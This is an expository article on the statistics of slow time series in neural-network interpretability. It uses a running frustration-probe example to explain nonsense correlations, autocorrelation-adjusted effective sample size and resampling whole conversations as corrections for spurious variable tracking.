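# Null models and control analyses for separating real variable tracking from shared slow change in neural networks

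## What it means to say that a network tracks a variable

Interpretability research studies which quantities an artificial neural network's internal activity carries and how that activity leads to the output. A common finding is that some part of this activity *tracks* a variable, meaning that it rises and falls with the variable as a text, conversation or task unfolds. The variable might be a speaker's mood or the amount of work left to do. The evidence is usually a correlation over time or a small model that predicts the variable well from the activity.

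A close match between a network's activity and a variable is weaker evidence of tracking than it looks when both change slowly. Two slow series can match closely even if they are unrelated, or because both follow elapsed time. Neuroscientists, economists and climate researchers faced this problem long before anyone studied the inside of a language model, and they developed most of the remedies. *Null models* estimate how closely the two series would match if they were unrelated. *Control analyses* check whether some other quantity explains the match.

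### Units and probes

A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, which each layer of the network updates in turn. A *unit* is any part of this activity that gives one number at each moment, such as a single neuron, one coordinate of the hidden state, or one learned feature.

Hidden states are hard to interpret directly, so researchers train a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to approximate each one as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary of learned features. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) gives the standard form as $\hat{x}^{(t)} = W f^{(t)} + b$, where $\hat{x}^{(t)}$ approximates the hidden state at token $t$, each column of $W$ is the direction of one feature, $b$ is a constant offset, and $f^{(t)}$ lists how strongly each feature is present. Almost all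 entries of $f^{(t)}$ are zero; the dictionaries in that study held 16,384 features, of which about 20 were allowed to be active per token. Researchers track one feature's entry from token to token and compare the resulting series with a variable.

A *probe* is a small model that predicts a variable from the network's internal activity. The simplest kind is linear, and its score is a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries, with fixed weights. There are several ways to get the weights. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had language models answer neutral questions, once when instructed to be happy and once when instructed to be sad. They rescaled the difference between the two average hidden states to get a direction, then projected later hidden states onto it to get happiness scores.

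### Where time enters

For a network, time is position in a sequence, and the steps can vary in size. The smallest is the token. Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, applied a probe for harmful output at every token a reasoning model generated and treated the results as a time series. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses whole reasoning steps, pairing the hidden state at the end of each with a label such as the current depth of a stack. In conversations, the natural step is the turn. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, averaged a model's activity within each turn and found that its projection on one direction drifted away from the usual assistant persona as a simulated user in distress kept talking. For a robot, the sequence is an episode, meaning one attempt at a task,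 and the target variable may be as simple as the fraction of the episode remaining.

### A frustration probe over 200 turns

Suppose a user and an AI assistant spend 200 turns trying to install some software. At each turn, a researcher averages the assistant's hidden states over the user's message and applies a probe for user frustration to the average. The researcher trained the probe beforehand on other text and keeps its weights fixed. Human raters score the frustration in the same messages from 0 to 10. The probe's readings and the human ratings both start low and rise slowly, and they correlate at 0.8 over the 200 turns. Does the probe track the user's frustration?

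*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reports that directions derived for 171 emotion words in Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 track the emotion relevant at each token. These directions mostly followed the emotion of the current passage rather than keeping a lasting record of anyone's mood. The model also had nearly unrelated directions for the current speaker's emotions and the other speaker's. A "frustration" score could therefore follow the assistant's tone when the ratings are about the user, and no statistical test would correct that mismatch.

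If the target variable is right, the correlation of 0.8 still has three possible explanations.

The correlation may be a *chance alignment*. The score might drift upward in this conversation because the topic has moved from one operating system to another, while the user grows frustrated for unrelated reasons. Over 200 turns, a slow series can do little more than rise, fall or bend once or twice, so two such series will often correlate. In the next conversation, the score might fall while frustration rises. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* gives a laboratory example. If an electrode loses a neuron after the first 100 trials of an experiment, the neuron will seem to signal whatever condition happened to fill those trials.

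Both series may also follow a *shared driver*, a third quantity such as turn number. People tire as a conversation goes on, and a network's hidden states carry much information about position. Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, trained linear classifiers to recognise which numbered step of a mathematics solution a model had reached. Accuracy for the first step was above 0.99 at every layer of all three models they studied. Any probe trained on such activity can pick up position by accident. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) notes that its own probes could have scored well by inferring position alone, so it adds position controls.

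Drift can also hide an association or reverse its sign. Martorell and Bianchi recorded their emotion probes' scores at every turn of 800 ten-turn conversations with eight models, and each time also asked the model to rate its own state with a number. For wellbeing, the ratings rose over the ten turns while the probe scores fell. After the analysis accounted for drift over turns, the association between ratings and probe scores was small but positive in all eight models. A plain correlation over turns would have mixed the opposite trends with this turn-by-turn association.

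The remaining possibility is a *real dependence* on frustration, meaning that the score at turn 120 would have been lower if the user had been calmer at that turn and the rest of the conversation had been the same. A good fit does not show such a dependence. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) trained a linear probe on a robot-control model to read the fraction of the episode remaining, and the probe explained 95% of the variance. The paper then swapped the object named in the instruction, an apple for a pear, so that the recorded movements no longer advanced the instructed task. The probe's output hardly changed, probably because it relied on the camera images alone. The paper calls the good fit *weak decodability* and reserves *strong decodability* for a probe that still gives the right answer after such a change.

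More than one of these explanations can hold at the same time. If a score depends on both frustration and turn number, the interesting quantity is how much of the 0.8 remains after the researcher accounts for turn number.

Even when a network's activity really depends on a variable, the network may not use that information. For example, hidden states may carry a trace of the user's frustration that no later layer acts on, and a probe will still find it. To test whether the network uses the information, a researcher has to intervene on the activity and look for a change in behaviour. When Bhardwaj and colleagues pushed the robot model's activity along the probe's direction, its actions did not shift towards those of a later stage of the task. Sofroniew and colleagues, however, changed Claude's preferences by adding emotion directions to its activity.

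### Slowness and stationarity

*Autocorrelation* is the correlation of a series with itself at a later time. In the running example, the researcher pairs each turn's frustration score with the score one turn earlier and correlates the 199 pairs. A result near 0 means that one turn's score is little help in predicting the next, and a result near 1 means that the score changes very little between turns.

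In *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, Schessl (2026) computed 66 turn-level measures over 202 conversations between people and language models. The average autocorrelation between adjacent turns ranged from 0.057, for the change in the text's meaning since the previous turn, to 0.928, for running totals. Running totals change slowly by construction, and researchers often make probe scores change slowly in the same way. Chrabąszcz and colleagues found that a probability read from the latest token alone changed by 0.26 on average from one token to the next, so they used the largest value so far in each dimension, which gave a stable curve.

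The network also adds slow change of its own. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (Cagnetta and Acevedo, 2026) defines the autocorrelation of a whole layer as $c(\tau) = \mathbb{E}[\phi_{T-\tau} \cdot \phi_T]$, the average dot product between its standardised activity at two positions $\tau$ tokens apart. In Google's Gemma 2 9B, this autocorrelation decayed more slowly in deeper layers, and removing the sparse-autoencoder features that stay active longest reduced it. Luo and colleagues found that most features fade quickly, while a small minority persist over many tokens and accumulate higher-level context such as the current subject. This complicates interpretability because the abstract quantities that people most want to find are likely to be among the slow ones.

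A process is *stationary* if its statistical properties do not depend on absolute time. The frustration score would be stationary if, over all the conversations that could have taken place, scores at turn 150 had the same distribution as scores at turn 50, and scores over any stretch of turns had the same joint distribution as scores over any later stretch of the same length.

Stationarity is defined over all the conversations that could have taken place, so nobody can determine it from one conversation alone. The same 200-turn climb in a score could come from a stationary process that wanders up in half of all conversations and down in the other half, or from a process that climbs in every conversation.

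*Nonsense correlations in neuroscience* (Kenneth Harris, 2021) describes an experiment that alternates between two kinds of block, each 50 to 70 trials long. If every session opens with the same kind of block, the ensemble of sessions is not stationary, because the probability of each kind of block depends on the trial number. The ensemble is stationary if the experimenter generates a very long sequence of blocks and starts each session at a random point in it, even though any one session still consists of a few long blocks.

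Evidence about stationarity has to come from comparing the same position across many runs. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) did this in *Priors in Time* with language models reading ordinary text, and found that the activity was not stationary because the number of dimensions it occupied grew steadily with position. Martorell and Bianchi's probe scores changed significantly between turn 1 and turn 10 in 28 of 32 combinations of model and emotion. A frustration score is probably not stationary either, if only because few users are frustrated at the start of a conversation.

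### Independence across repeats

With the ensemble in place, Harris can say exactly what it means for two series to be unrelated. Write $\mathbf{x}$ for the entire history of the probe score, all 200 values, and $\mathbf{y}$ for the entire history of the ratings. The two are independent if

$$P(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{y}) = P(\mathbf{x})\,P(\mathbf{y}),$$

where the probabilities describe how often each outcome would occur over endless repeats of the whole experiment. Each series may be as autocorrelated as one likes. The definition rules out only links between them: no score at any turn may carry information about a rating at any turn.

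The unit of observation is the whole conversation, so 400 probe readings from one conversation count as a single observation. Reading the probe at every token would produce many more numbers, but the researcher would still have very little idea whether the next conversation would look the same. Schessl explains that turns cannot count as separate observations because the assistant's reply depends on everything said before it, and the user's next message depends on that reply. Statisticians call counting them separately *pseudoreplication*. Schessl surveyed about 30 papers with turn-level statistics on language-model conversations and found that 26 made no correction for it.

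A single run can still support a valid test, but only under an assumption that data from the run cannot justify. According to Harris, it is enough to assume either that one of the series is stationary or that the experimenter generated one of them at random by a known rule.

Under this definition, two variables can share a driver and correlate in every conversation, yet still be independent. Suppose that in every conversation the score equals 0.01 times the turn number plus random noise with standard deviation 0.2, and the rating equals 0.02 times the turn number plus separate noise with standard deviation 0.5. The two correlate at about 0.87 within a typical conversation, but they are independent by Harris's formula. Across a thousand conversations, those with an unusually high score at turn 120 have no higher ratings at that turn than the rest. A driver that varies between conversations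 can make the two dependent. If some installations are harder than others, and difficulty raises both the score and the frustration, then the two histories depend on each other across conversations with no direct link between them. Harris gives the example of a laboratory where recording quality and an animal's performance both decline from one session to the next. Evidence against independence therefore doesn't by itself show that the probe responds to frustration.

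The experimenter also has to decide what counts as a repeat. A repeat could use new users with new problems, the same user messages with freshly sampled replies, or a network retrained from scratch. Each choice defines a different ensemble, and a result about one may not hold for the others. Repeats are easier to collect from language models than from brains, because a laboratory often cannot record from the same neurons on another day, while anyone with access to a network can apply the same probe to a thousand conversations.

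### From null hypothesis to p-value

The *null hypothesis* is the claim that a researcher uses a test to try to rule out. In the running example, it is the claim that the history of scores and the history of ratings are independent across repeats. The researcher also picks a test statistic, a single number that measures how strongly the two histories match. Here it is their correlation over 200 turns.

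The *null distribution* is the distribution of correlations we would see if there were no link between the scores and the ratings. Suppose we had 1,000 conversations in which the null hypothesis is true and the scores and ratings change as slowly as the real ones. The *p-value* is the share of their 1,000 correlations that are at least as extreme as the observed one. If the observed correlation is 0.8 and 300 of the 1,000 are at least that strong in either direction, the p-value is 0.3 and the original result is unremarkable. If only 4 are, the p-value is 0.004. The textbook formula for the significance of a correlation assumes that the 200 turns are independent, which makes its null distribution much too narrow for slowly changing series.

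The *false positive rate* is how often a test indicates a link when there is none. If a researcher reports a finding whenever the p-value is below 0.05, they expect to be wrong in 5% of the cases where frustration and the score are unrelated. A test's actual rate may differ, so it needs to be measured. Harris measured it for several methods by generating slow "neurons" and slow "behaviour" independently 1,000 times and counting how often each method indicated a link.

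Outside a simulation, researchers don't have 1,000 conversations in which the null hypothesis is known to hold, so they use *surrogates*, which are artificial series that keep chosen properties of a real series but break its link with the other series. For the frustration ratings, a surrogate could be a made-up curve that starts low, climbs and wanders much as the human ratings do, but is generated without reference to the probe. The result depends on which properties the surrogates keep. If they jump about more than the real ratings, they will seldom match a slowly rising score, and the 0.8 will look far more surprising than it is.

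## How unrelated slow signals come to look correlated

Between 1866 and 1911, the share of marriages conducted by the Church of England and the death rate both fell. In *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, the statistician G. Udny Yule (1926) calculated that the two series had a correlation of 0.95 over those 46 years. By the usual formula, the correlation between two unrelated series of that length has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{46}$, or about 0.147, so 0.95 is 6.45 standard deviations from zero, and the odds against it are many millions to one. Yule still thought the correlation was meaningless, and called such results *nonsense correlations*.

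Yule thought the match was a fluke that would disappear with a much longer record of both series, although scientific progress could conceivably have weakened both the Church and disease. If the match was a fluke, the usual formula had to be badly wrong. Yule traced the error to its assumption that each year's value is independent of the others, when in fact each was close to the one before.

### Yule's curves and cards

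Yule took two sine curves a quarter of a cycle apart, which have zero correlation over a full cycle. Over a short window, each curve is nearly a straight line, so the correlation is usually close to +1 or −1, depending on where the window falls, and values near the true correlation of zero are the rarest. Short windows can also reverse the sign of a real correlation. When Yule shifted the curves so that their true correlation was +0.5 and used windows a fifth of a cycle long, 32% of the windows gave a negative correlation, and about 13% gave one below −0.8.

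Real data are not sine curves, so Yule made random series by drawing numbered cards from a shuffled pack, and correlated them in sets of ten values. With independent draws, 600 correlations had a standard deviation of 0.32, as the usual formula predicts. Yule then used running totals of independent draws. Such a series is a *random walk*, in which each value is the previous one plus a random step. The standard deviation of the correlations rose to 0.51, and large correlations in either direction became common.

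For a still smoother series, Yule made each step the sum of 11 successive draws, so a step up usually followed another step up. More than a third of the 600 correlations were beyond ±0.9, and 58% were beyond ±0.8. Unrelated series are therefore most likely to look strongly correlated when each keeps moving in one direction for most of the sample.

These artificial series had no lasting trend, so over a long enough run they would have been uncorrelated with time. But each tended to rise or fall over any short stretch, and such drifts can line up by chance, as in the frustration example.

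### The variance of a correlation

For stationary series, we can work out how large the chance correlations will be. Suppose that the probe scores $x_t$ and the frustration ratings $y_t$ are independent and stationary, and rescale each to have mean 0 and variance 1. Their correlation over $n$ turns is approximately

$$r \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} x_t y_t .$$

Its average over many conversations is zero, so its variance is the average of $r^2$. Squaring the sum gives one term for every pair of turns $s$ and $t$:

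$$\mathrm{Var}(r) \approx \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{s}\sum_{t} \mathbb{E}[x_s x_t y_s y_t] = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{s}\sum_{t} \rho_x(s-t)\,\rho_y(s-t).$$

The second step uses independence, which lets us split the expectation into $\mathbb{E}[x_s x_t]$ times $\mathbb{E}[y_s y_t]$. Each of these is an autocorrelation at lag $s-t$, written $\rho_x$ for the scores and $\rho_y$ for the ratings. A lag of $k$ turns occurs in $n-|k|$ of the pairs. If the autocorrelations die out at lags much shorter than $n$, we can replace that count by $n$ and get

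$$\mathrm{Var}(r) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=-\infty}^{\infty} \rho_x(k)\,\rho_y(k).$$

*Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation* (Afyouni, Smith and Nichols, 2019) traces results of this kind to the statistician Bartlett, who in 1935 published a version for a simple kind of series. In the variance formula, the term for lag zero equals 1 and on its own gives the textbook variance of $1/n$. All the other terms come from autocorrelation.

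Because each term is a product, a slow series causes no trouble if the other series has no autocorrelation. Granger, Hyung and Jeon (1998), in *Spurious Regressions with Stationary Series*, confirmed this by simulation. When they compared a random walk with independent noise over 100 time points, a nominal 5% test found a link in about 5% of runs. Afyouni and colleagues correlated brain-scan activity in one region of one person's brain with 114 regions of a different person's brain. The ordinary test found 40 significant correlations where chance should have given about six, but correcting for autocorrelation made almost no difference for a region whose activity had almost no autocorrelation.

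The sum can also be large for series that oscillate. If two series repeat with the same period, their autocorrelations are positive and negative at the same lags, so the products of those autocorrelations are mostly positive. Yuan and Shou (2024), in *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series*, give the example of two unconnected simulated ecosystems in which predator and prey populations cycle. The prey populations of the two systems often correlate. In a conversation, any two measures that alternate between the user's turns and the assistant's could correlate for a similar reason.

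### A worked example

The simplest model of a slow stationary series is the *first-order autoregressive process*, $x_t = \phi_x x_{t-1} + \text{noise}$. Each value is a fixed fraction $\phi_x$ of the previous one plus fresh noise, and the autocorrelation at lag $k$ is $\phi_x^{|k|}$. If both series are of this kind and $a = \phi_x \phi_y$, the sum over lags is a geometric series:

$$\mathrm{Var}(r) \approx \frac{1}{n}\left(1 + 2a + 2a^2 + \dots\right) = \frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1+a}{1-a}.$$

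Suppose the frustration scores and ratings each have a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.95 over 200 turns. Then $a$ is $0.95^2 = 0.9025$, and the variance is $1.9025/0.0975 \approx 19.5$ times the textbook value. Dividing by 200 gives 0.0976, so the standard deviation is 0.31, compared with 0.07 from the textbook formula. The effective sample size is therefore about ten independent turns.

Under the ordinary test, a correlation is significant at the 5% level when it is beyond $\pm 1.96 \times 0.0707$, or about ±0.139. This threshold is only 0.44 of the true standard deviation, and a normally distributed quantity is more than 0.44 standard deviations from its mean about 66% of the time. The test would therefore give a false positive in about two of every three conversations in which the scores and ratings were unrelated.

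A longer conversation would not lower this rate. With 2,000 turns, the chance correlations would be smaller, but the threshold would shrink in the same proportion. Granger and colleagues simulated 1,000 pairs of independent series at each of several lengths and counted how often the ordinary test found a link:

| Lag-one autocorrelation of both series | 100 time points | 10,000 time points | Theory for very long series |
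|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3% | 4.3% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 13.3% | 12.2% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 29.1% | 30.6% | 30% |
| 0.9 | 51.5% | 52.3% | 53% |
| 1 (random walk) | 77.0% | 97.6% | 100% |

Taking more readings from the same conversation makes the test worse. If the researcher takes ten readings per turn and both series change as fast as before, there are 2,000 readings, but the autocorrelation between neighbouring readings rises from 0.95 to about 0.995. The formula still gives a standard deviation of 0.31, because the extra readings add no independent movement. The test's threshold falls to ±0.044, and the false positive rate rises from 66% to about 89%.

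### Random walks

The formula fails as the autocorrelation approaches 1. For two series with autocorrelation 0.99 over 200 turns, it gives a standard deviation of 0.71, which is larger than the standard deviation for two random walks. Correlations between random walks need separate treatment because a random walk is not stationary and wanders further from its starting point over time.

Economists ran into this problem because many economic series, such as prices, behave much like random walks. Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, complained that respected journals kept printing equations that fitted almost perfectly but left strongly autocorrelated errors. They generated 100 pairs of independent random walks, each 50 steps long, and about three-quarters of the pairs showed a significant relationship under the ordinary 5% test. The test statistic averaged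 4.5 in absolute value, when it should have averaged about 0.8. They estimated that the threshold for significance should be 11.2 rather than the usual 2.

In a further set of simulations, increasing the number of unrelated random walks used as predictors from one to five raised the false positive rate from 76% to 96% and the average adjusted R² from 0.26 to 0.59.

Granger and Newbold had only simulations of short series. Phillips (1986), in *Understanding spurious regressions in econometrics*, proved that longer series do not help. For independent random walks, the usual test statistics grow without limit as the series get longer, and the false positive rate approaches 100%.

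Two independent random walks can correlate strongly however long they are, because a random walk looks much the same at every scale. A walk of 10,000 steps has a few large swings, just as a walk of 100 steps does, so chance matches between two walks don't cancel out as the walks get longer. The swings get bigger, but correlation doesn't depend on their size. Ernst, Shepp and Wyner, in *Yule's "Nonsense Correlation" Solved!*, calculated that the standard deviation of the correlation between two long random walks is nearly 0.5. In their simulation with 10,000 steps, the middle 95% of correlations ran from −0.83 to 0.83. The ordinary test's threshold falls from about ±0.28 at 50 steps to ±0.02 at 10,000, so nearly every pair of long walks counts as significantly correlated.

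The significance of the frustration probe's correlation of 0.8 therefore depends on how strongly each series is autocorrelated. If the turns were independent, the correlation would be more than 11 standard deviations from zero. If both series were stationary with autocorrelation 0.95, it would be about 2.6 standard deviations from zero, still fairly surprising. If both were random walks, it would fall inside the range that covers 95% of chance results. But 200 turns may be too few to tell an autocorrelation of 0.95 from a random walk. Yule warned that a short sample may be quite inadequate for estimating a series' own autocorrelations.

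### Harris's simulated neurons

Probes usually combine many units, and some variables switch between a few values instead of drifting. Harris simulated both situations with data designed to resemble brain recordings. Each simulated session had 10 neurons and 200 trials. A neuron's firing rate was a sum of smooth steps up or down at random times, plus a small amount of slowly varying noise. Each neuron had two steps on average, and each step took a few tens of trials to complete.

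Harris used the neurons to predict one of two kinds of behavioural variable. The *block* variable switched between 0 and 1 with the alternating blocks of 50 to 70 trials introduced above. It might represent which of two actions is more likely to earn a reward. The *continuous* variable, which might represent running speed, was generated in the same way as the firing rates. For each kind of variable, Harris simulated two scenarios. In one, Harris generated the neurons and the behaviour separately. In the other, Harris added the behavioural variable to each neuron's rate, multiplied by a small random weight with a standard deviation of 0.1. Harris ran each of the four scenarios 1,000 times.

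In every run, a linear regression predicted the behavioural variable from all 10 firing rates. Harris assessed the fit with the F-test, the standard test of whether a regression explains more variance than expected by chance when trials are independent. The F-test was significant in all 1,000 runs of all four scenarios. With no real link, its false positive rate was 100%, so a significant result did not show whether the neurons carried the variable.

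This is worse than the 66% in the worked example, partly because the regression used 10 slow series as predictors. A session of 200 trials contains only about three block switches. Some neurons will change their firing rate near one of those switches by chance, and the regression can give these neurons large weights and use the others to correct the remaining errors.

Hidden states often have thousands of coordinates, and a linear probe with more coordinates than turns can usually fit any set of ratings exactly if it is trained and tested on the same conversation. The frustration probe avoids this problem because the researcher fixed its weights on other text. It contributes only one slow series to the comparison, so the size of the network does not make a chance correlation more likely. Testing thousands of units one at a time creates a separate problem.

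### Mouse neurons and cryptocurrency prices

*Neurons in the mouse brain correlate with cryptocurrency price* (Meijer, 2021) showed the effect with real recordings and a variable the brain could not have tracked. The recordings came from a public dataset of 40,010 neurons in 58 mice watching visual stimuli. Meijer computed each neuron's firing rate in every minute of its session and correlated it with Bitcoin and Ethereum prices during the same minutes.

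In the ordinary test, 70.5% of neurons were significantly correlated with Bitcoin prices and 68.8% with Ethereum prices, with some correlations above 0.85. When Meijer replaced the prices with random numbers, which have no autocorrelation, only 4.9% of neurons were significant, close to the 5% expected by chance. Filtering the slow trends out of the prices greatly reduced the number of significant neurons, while filtering out faster fluctuations slightly increased it.

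One-minute averages are unusually long for neuroscience, so Meijer repeated the analysis with spike counts from 500 windows of 300 milliseconds at random times in the session. About 60% of neurons still correlated with each currency, because shortening the windows does not remove the slow drift from one window to the next.

With 40,010 tests, about 2,000 neurons should pass at the 5% level by chance, so researchers usually correct for multiple tests. The strictest common correction, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the significance level by the number of tests. Here each neuron would need a p-value of about one in a million. Yet 34.7% of neurons passed for Bitcoin and 33.9% for Ethereum.

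The Bonferroni correction fails here because it assumes each p-value is correct and adjusts only for the number of tests. If the null distribution is too narrow, the p-values are already too small. In the worked example, correcting for 40,010 tests would raise the threshold from ±0.139 to about ±0.34. That is almost five standard deviations by the textbook formula but only 1.1 standard deviations of the true null distribution, so about 27% of unrelated units would still pass. Methods that control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those reported, have the same problem because they also start from the individual p-values.

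The false positives also tend to come in groups, because all the neurons in one session were compared with the same stretch of the price history. If Bitcoin climbed throughout that stretch, every neuron whose firing drifted steadily up or down would have correlated with it. The correlations found in the roughly 28,000 significant neurons are therefore far from independent.

The same would happen if a researcher tested all 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder against the frustration ratings from one conversation. By the variance formula, the errors would come mainly from the minority of persistent features that Luo and colleagues found. These features would tend to rank highest by correlation, even if none of them were related to the user's mood.

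## Correcting the sample size or removing slow change before testing

A researcher can adapt the ordinary test to slow series either by counting fewer independent observations or by removing the slow change and testing the remainder. Both methods require a good estimate of how autocorrelated the series are, which is hard to get from 200 turns.

### Effective sample size

The *effective sample size*, $\nu$, is the number of independent observations that would give the correlation the same variance as the autocorrelated data. Independent observations give a variance of $1/n$, so we set the variance formula from the previous section equal to $1/\nu$ and get

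$$\nu = \frac{n}{\sum_k \rho_x(k)\,\rho_y(k)}.$$

If both series are first-order autoregressive, with lag-one autocorrelations $a$ and $b$, this becomes

$$\nu = n\,\frac{1-ab}{1+ab}.$$

Medrano, Kheddar and Ramdani (2024), in *Assessing Time Series Correlation Significance*, use $\nu$ to test whether two series are related. If they are unrelated, $\sqrt{\nu-3}\,\operatorname{arctanh}(r)$ approximately follows a standard normal distribution. The arctanh stretches the scale near ±1, where correlations bunch up. The frustration probe had a correlation of 0.8 over 200 turns. If both series have an autocorrelation of 0.95, $\nu$ is about 10, the test statistic is 2.96 and the p-value is about 0.003. Without the correction, the statistic would be 15.4.

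The first-order formula assumes that both series are stationary, that they are unrelated at every lag, that their autocorrelations decay geometrically, and that the conversation is much longer than the time those autocorrelations take to decay. Autocorrelations often do not decay geometrically. When Afyouni and colleagues paired brain regions from different people, the first-order formula gave far too many false positives, while versions that summed over the whole estimated autocorrelation kept the rate at 5%. In their simulations, the first-order formula's false positive rate was as low as 2% for some kinds of series and above 7% for others, and using longer series did not correct these errors.

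All these versions also assume that the true correlation is zero. When it was 0.5, they overstated the standard deviation of the estimate by more than 30%, even for series with no autocorrelation. Afyouni and colleagues derived a formula that allows for a nonzero correlation. For one pair of regions with a correlation of 0.8, the formula raised the test statistic from 6.9 to 15.3. However, it gave too many false positives when the series were short and strongly autocorrelated, as the frustration series are.

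### Estimating autocorrelation from a short series

To estimate an autocorrelation, the researcher subtracts the series' own average. In a short sample, that average follows the slow swings, so subtracting it removes some of the slow change and the estimate comes out too low. For a first-order series with autocorrelation $\phi$, the shortfall is roughly $(1+3\phi)/n$. Over 200 turns, a true value of 0.97 gives an estimate of about 0.95 on average.

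That small error has a large effect. If both frustration series really have an autocorrelation of 0.97, the effective sample size is 6 instead of 10, and the p-value rises from 0.003 to about 0.05. *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* (Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein, 2018) raises this problem for recordings from animals that are learning which actions are rewarded. The relevant autocorrelations span tens of trials, and a few hundred trials are too few to estimate them without substantial bias.

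Summing over many lags can produce the opposite error, an effective sample size that is too small. At long lags the true autocorrelation is close to zero, but the estimates are noisy. When Medrano and colleagues squared the estimates, as the formula requires for two series of the same kind, the noise no longer cancelled out and the sum was too large. Researchers therefore usually ignore long lags. Afyouni and colleagues tried stopping the sum either at a fifth of the series' length or at the first lag where the autocorrelation was not significantly different from zero.

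Medrano and colleagues avoid the sum by assuming that the autocorrelation falls off along a Gaussian curve. With both series rescaled to variance 1, they need only the variances of the rates of change $\dot{x}$ and $\dot{y}$:

$$\nu = n\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{var}(\dot{x}) + \mathrm{var}(\dot{y})}{2\pi}}.$$

This method worked better than the usual estimates on very smooth simulated series, but it is a poor choice for jagged ones. For first-order frustration series, with turn-to-turn differences as the rates of change, it would give about 36 effective turns when the correct number is 10.

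### Schessl's 202 conversations

Schessl applied such a correction to the 66 conversation measures mentioned earlier. The 202 conversations contained 11,639 turn pairs, each a user message with its reply. A language model gave every pair three yes-or-no labels, one of which recorded whether the reply was manipulative. Schessl pooled the turn pairs from all conversations and correlated each measure with each label. After a standard correction for multiple tests, 81 associations were significant. Schessl then tested each one again in two ways, using effective sample size and resampling conversations. Only 47 passed both tests, and the other 34 (42%) failed. Schessl presents the 42% as specific to these conversations and measures, not as a general rate.

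Schessl calculated that the 11,639 turn pairs were equivalent to 10,394 independent pairs for the measures with the lowest average autocorrelation (0.057), and to only 435 for those with the highest (0.928). But the formula used, $n(1-a)/(1+a)$, where $a$ is the autocorrelation of the measure alone, gives the effective sample size for estimating the average of one series. The effective sample size for a correlation depends equally on the label's autocorrelation.

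The two formulas give different results in Schessl's own example, where a measure with autocorrelation 0.8 has a correlation of 0.15 with a label over 200 turns, and the uncorrected p-value is 0.034. The single-series formula gives 22 effective turns and a p-value of about 0.5. If the label also has an autocorrelation of 0.8, the two-series formula gives 44 effective turns and a p-value of about 0.33. If the labels are independent from turn to turn, all 200 turns count and the p-value remains 0.034. The single-series formula is right only when the label's autocorrelation is close to 1, meaning that the label hardly ever changes within a conversation. Otherwise it is too strict. Schessl uses the same formula to estimate that, for the slowest measures, the pooled test would give false positives about 70% of the time even with random labels drawn independently for each turn. Such labels have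 no autocorrelation, so under the two-series formula every turn pair counts and the false positive rate would be the usual 5%.

Schessl describes the associations that failed the correction as artifacts, but failing means only that the data cannot rule out chance. Real but weak associations will often fail too, and the paper's own replication test suggests that some did. Schessl ran the analysis on 152 conversations and held out 50. Of the 44 associations that passed the correction in the first set, 25 (57%) were significant again in the second, in the same direction and after correction. Of the 30 that had passed only the pooled test, 9 (30%) met the same standard, while chance alone would have produced about one. Several of those nine were probably real, or at least reflected lasting habits of the few participants. The gap between 57% and 30% is also weak evidence for this particular correction,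 because any stricter threshold would have selected stronger associations, which replicate more often.

A measure's autocorrelation did not determine which associations survived the correction. For the manipulation label, all three associations with rolling-window measures passed despite an average autocorrelation of 0.91, while both associations with compression-based measures failed at 0.11. When Schessl replaced the best single measure with an exponentially weighted average of its recent values, its correlation with the label doubled from 0.08 to 0.16 and its autocorrelation rose from 0.06 to 0.70. The correction widened the 95% confidence interval for the smoothed measure's correlation from 0.142–0.178 to 0.118–0.202. Smoothing a probe score can therefore be worthwhile, as long as the test allows for the extra autocorrelation.

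### Resampling whole conversations

Schessl's other test, a *cluster bootstrap*, treats each conversation as a cluster of dependent turns and does not require an estimate of autocorrelation. It draws 202 conversations at random with replacement from the original 202, so some appear several times and others not at all. It pools their turns, computes the correlation, and repeats the whole procedure 2,000 times. The p-value is twice the share of these correlations that fall on whichever side of zero has fewer.

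Each drawn conversation keeps its turns in order, which preserves their autocorrelation. If a few long conversations produced the result by chance, the correlation will vary widely depending on how often they appear in each resample. The bootstrap also allows for lasting differences between conversations, which the effective-sample-size formula misses. For example, one user might write angrily throughout a conversation whose topic happens to keep a probe's readings high. *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap* applies the same idea to speech recognition, resampling blocks of utterances to test whether two systems' error rates differ.

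*Cluster-robust standard errors* reach a similar result with a formula. Suppose a researcher regresses the ratings on the probe scores. Write $x_{jt}$ for the score at turn $t$ of conversation $j$, minus the overall average, and $e_{jt}$ for the regression's error at that turn. Apart from small-sample adjustments, the estimated variance of the slope is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\hat\beta) = \frac{\sum_j \left(\sum_t x_{jt}\,e_{jt}\right)^2}{\left(\sum_j\sum_t x_{jt}^2\right)^2}.$$

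The formula sums the products $x_{jt}e_{jt}$ within each conversation before squaring. In slow series, neighbouring products tend to have the same sign, so they add together instead of cancelling, which increases the variance. A formula for independent turns leaves out this increase because it squares each product separately.

Both methods need many independent clusters. A single 200-turn conversation leaves nothing to resample, and with only a handful of conversations, both methods tend to understate the uncertainty. The Transmitter warns that the bootstrap looks simple but fails in some circumstances, and having too few clusters is one of them. The conversations must also be independent of each other, but Schessl's 202 conversations came from only five users. Resampling them can show whether an association would hold in more conversations with these five people, but it provides very little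 evidence about other users.

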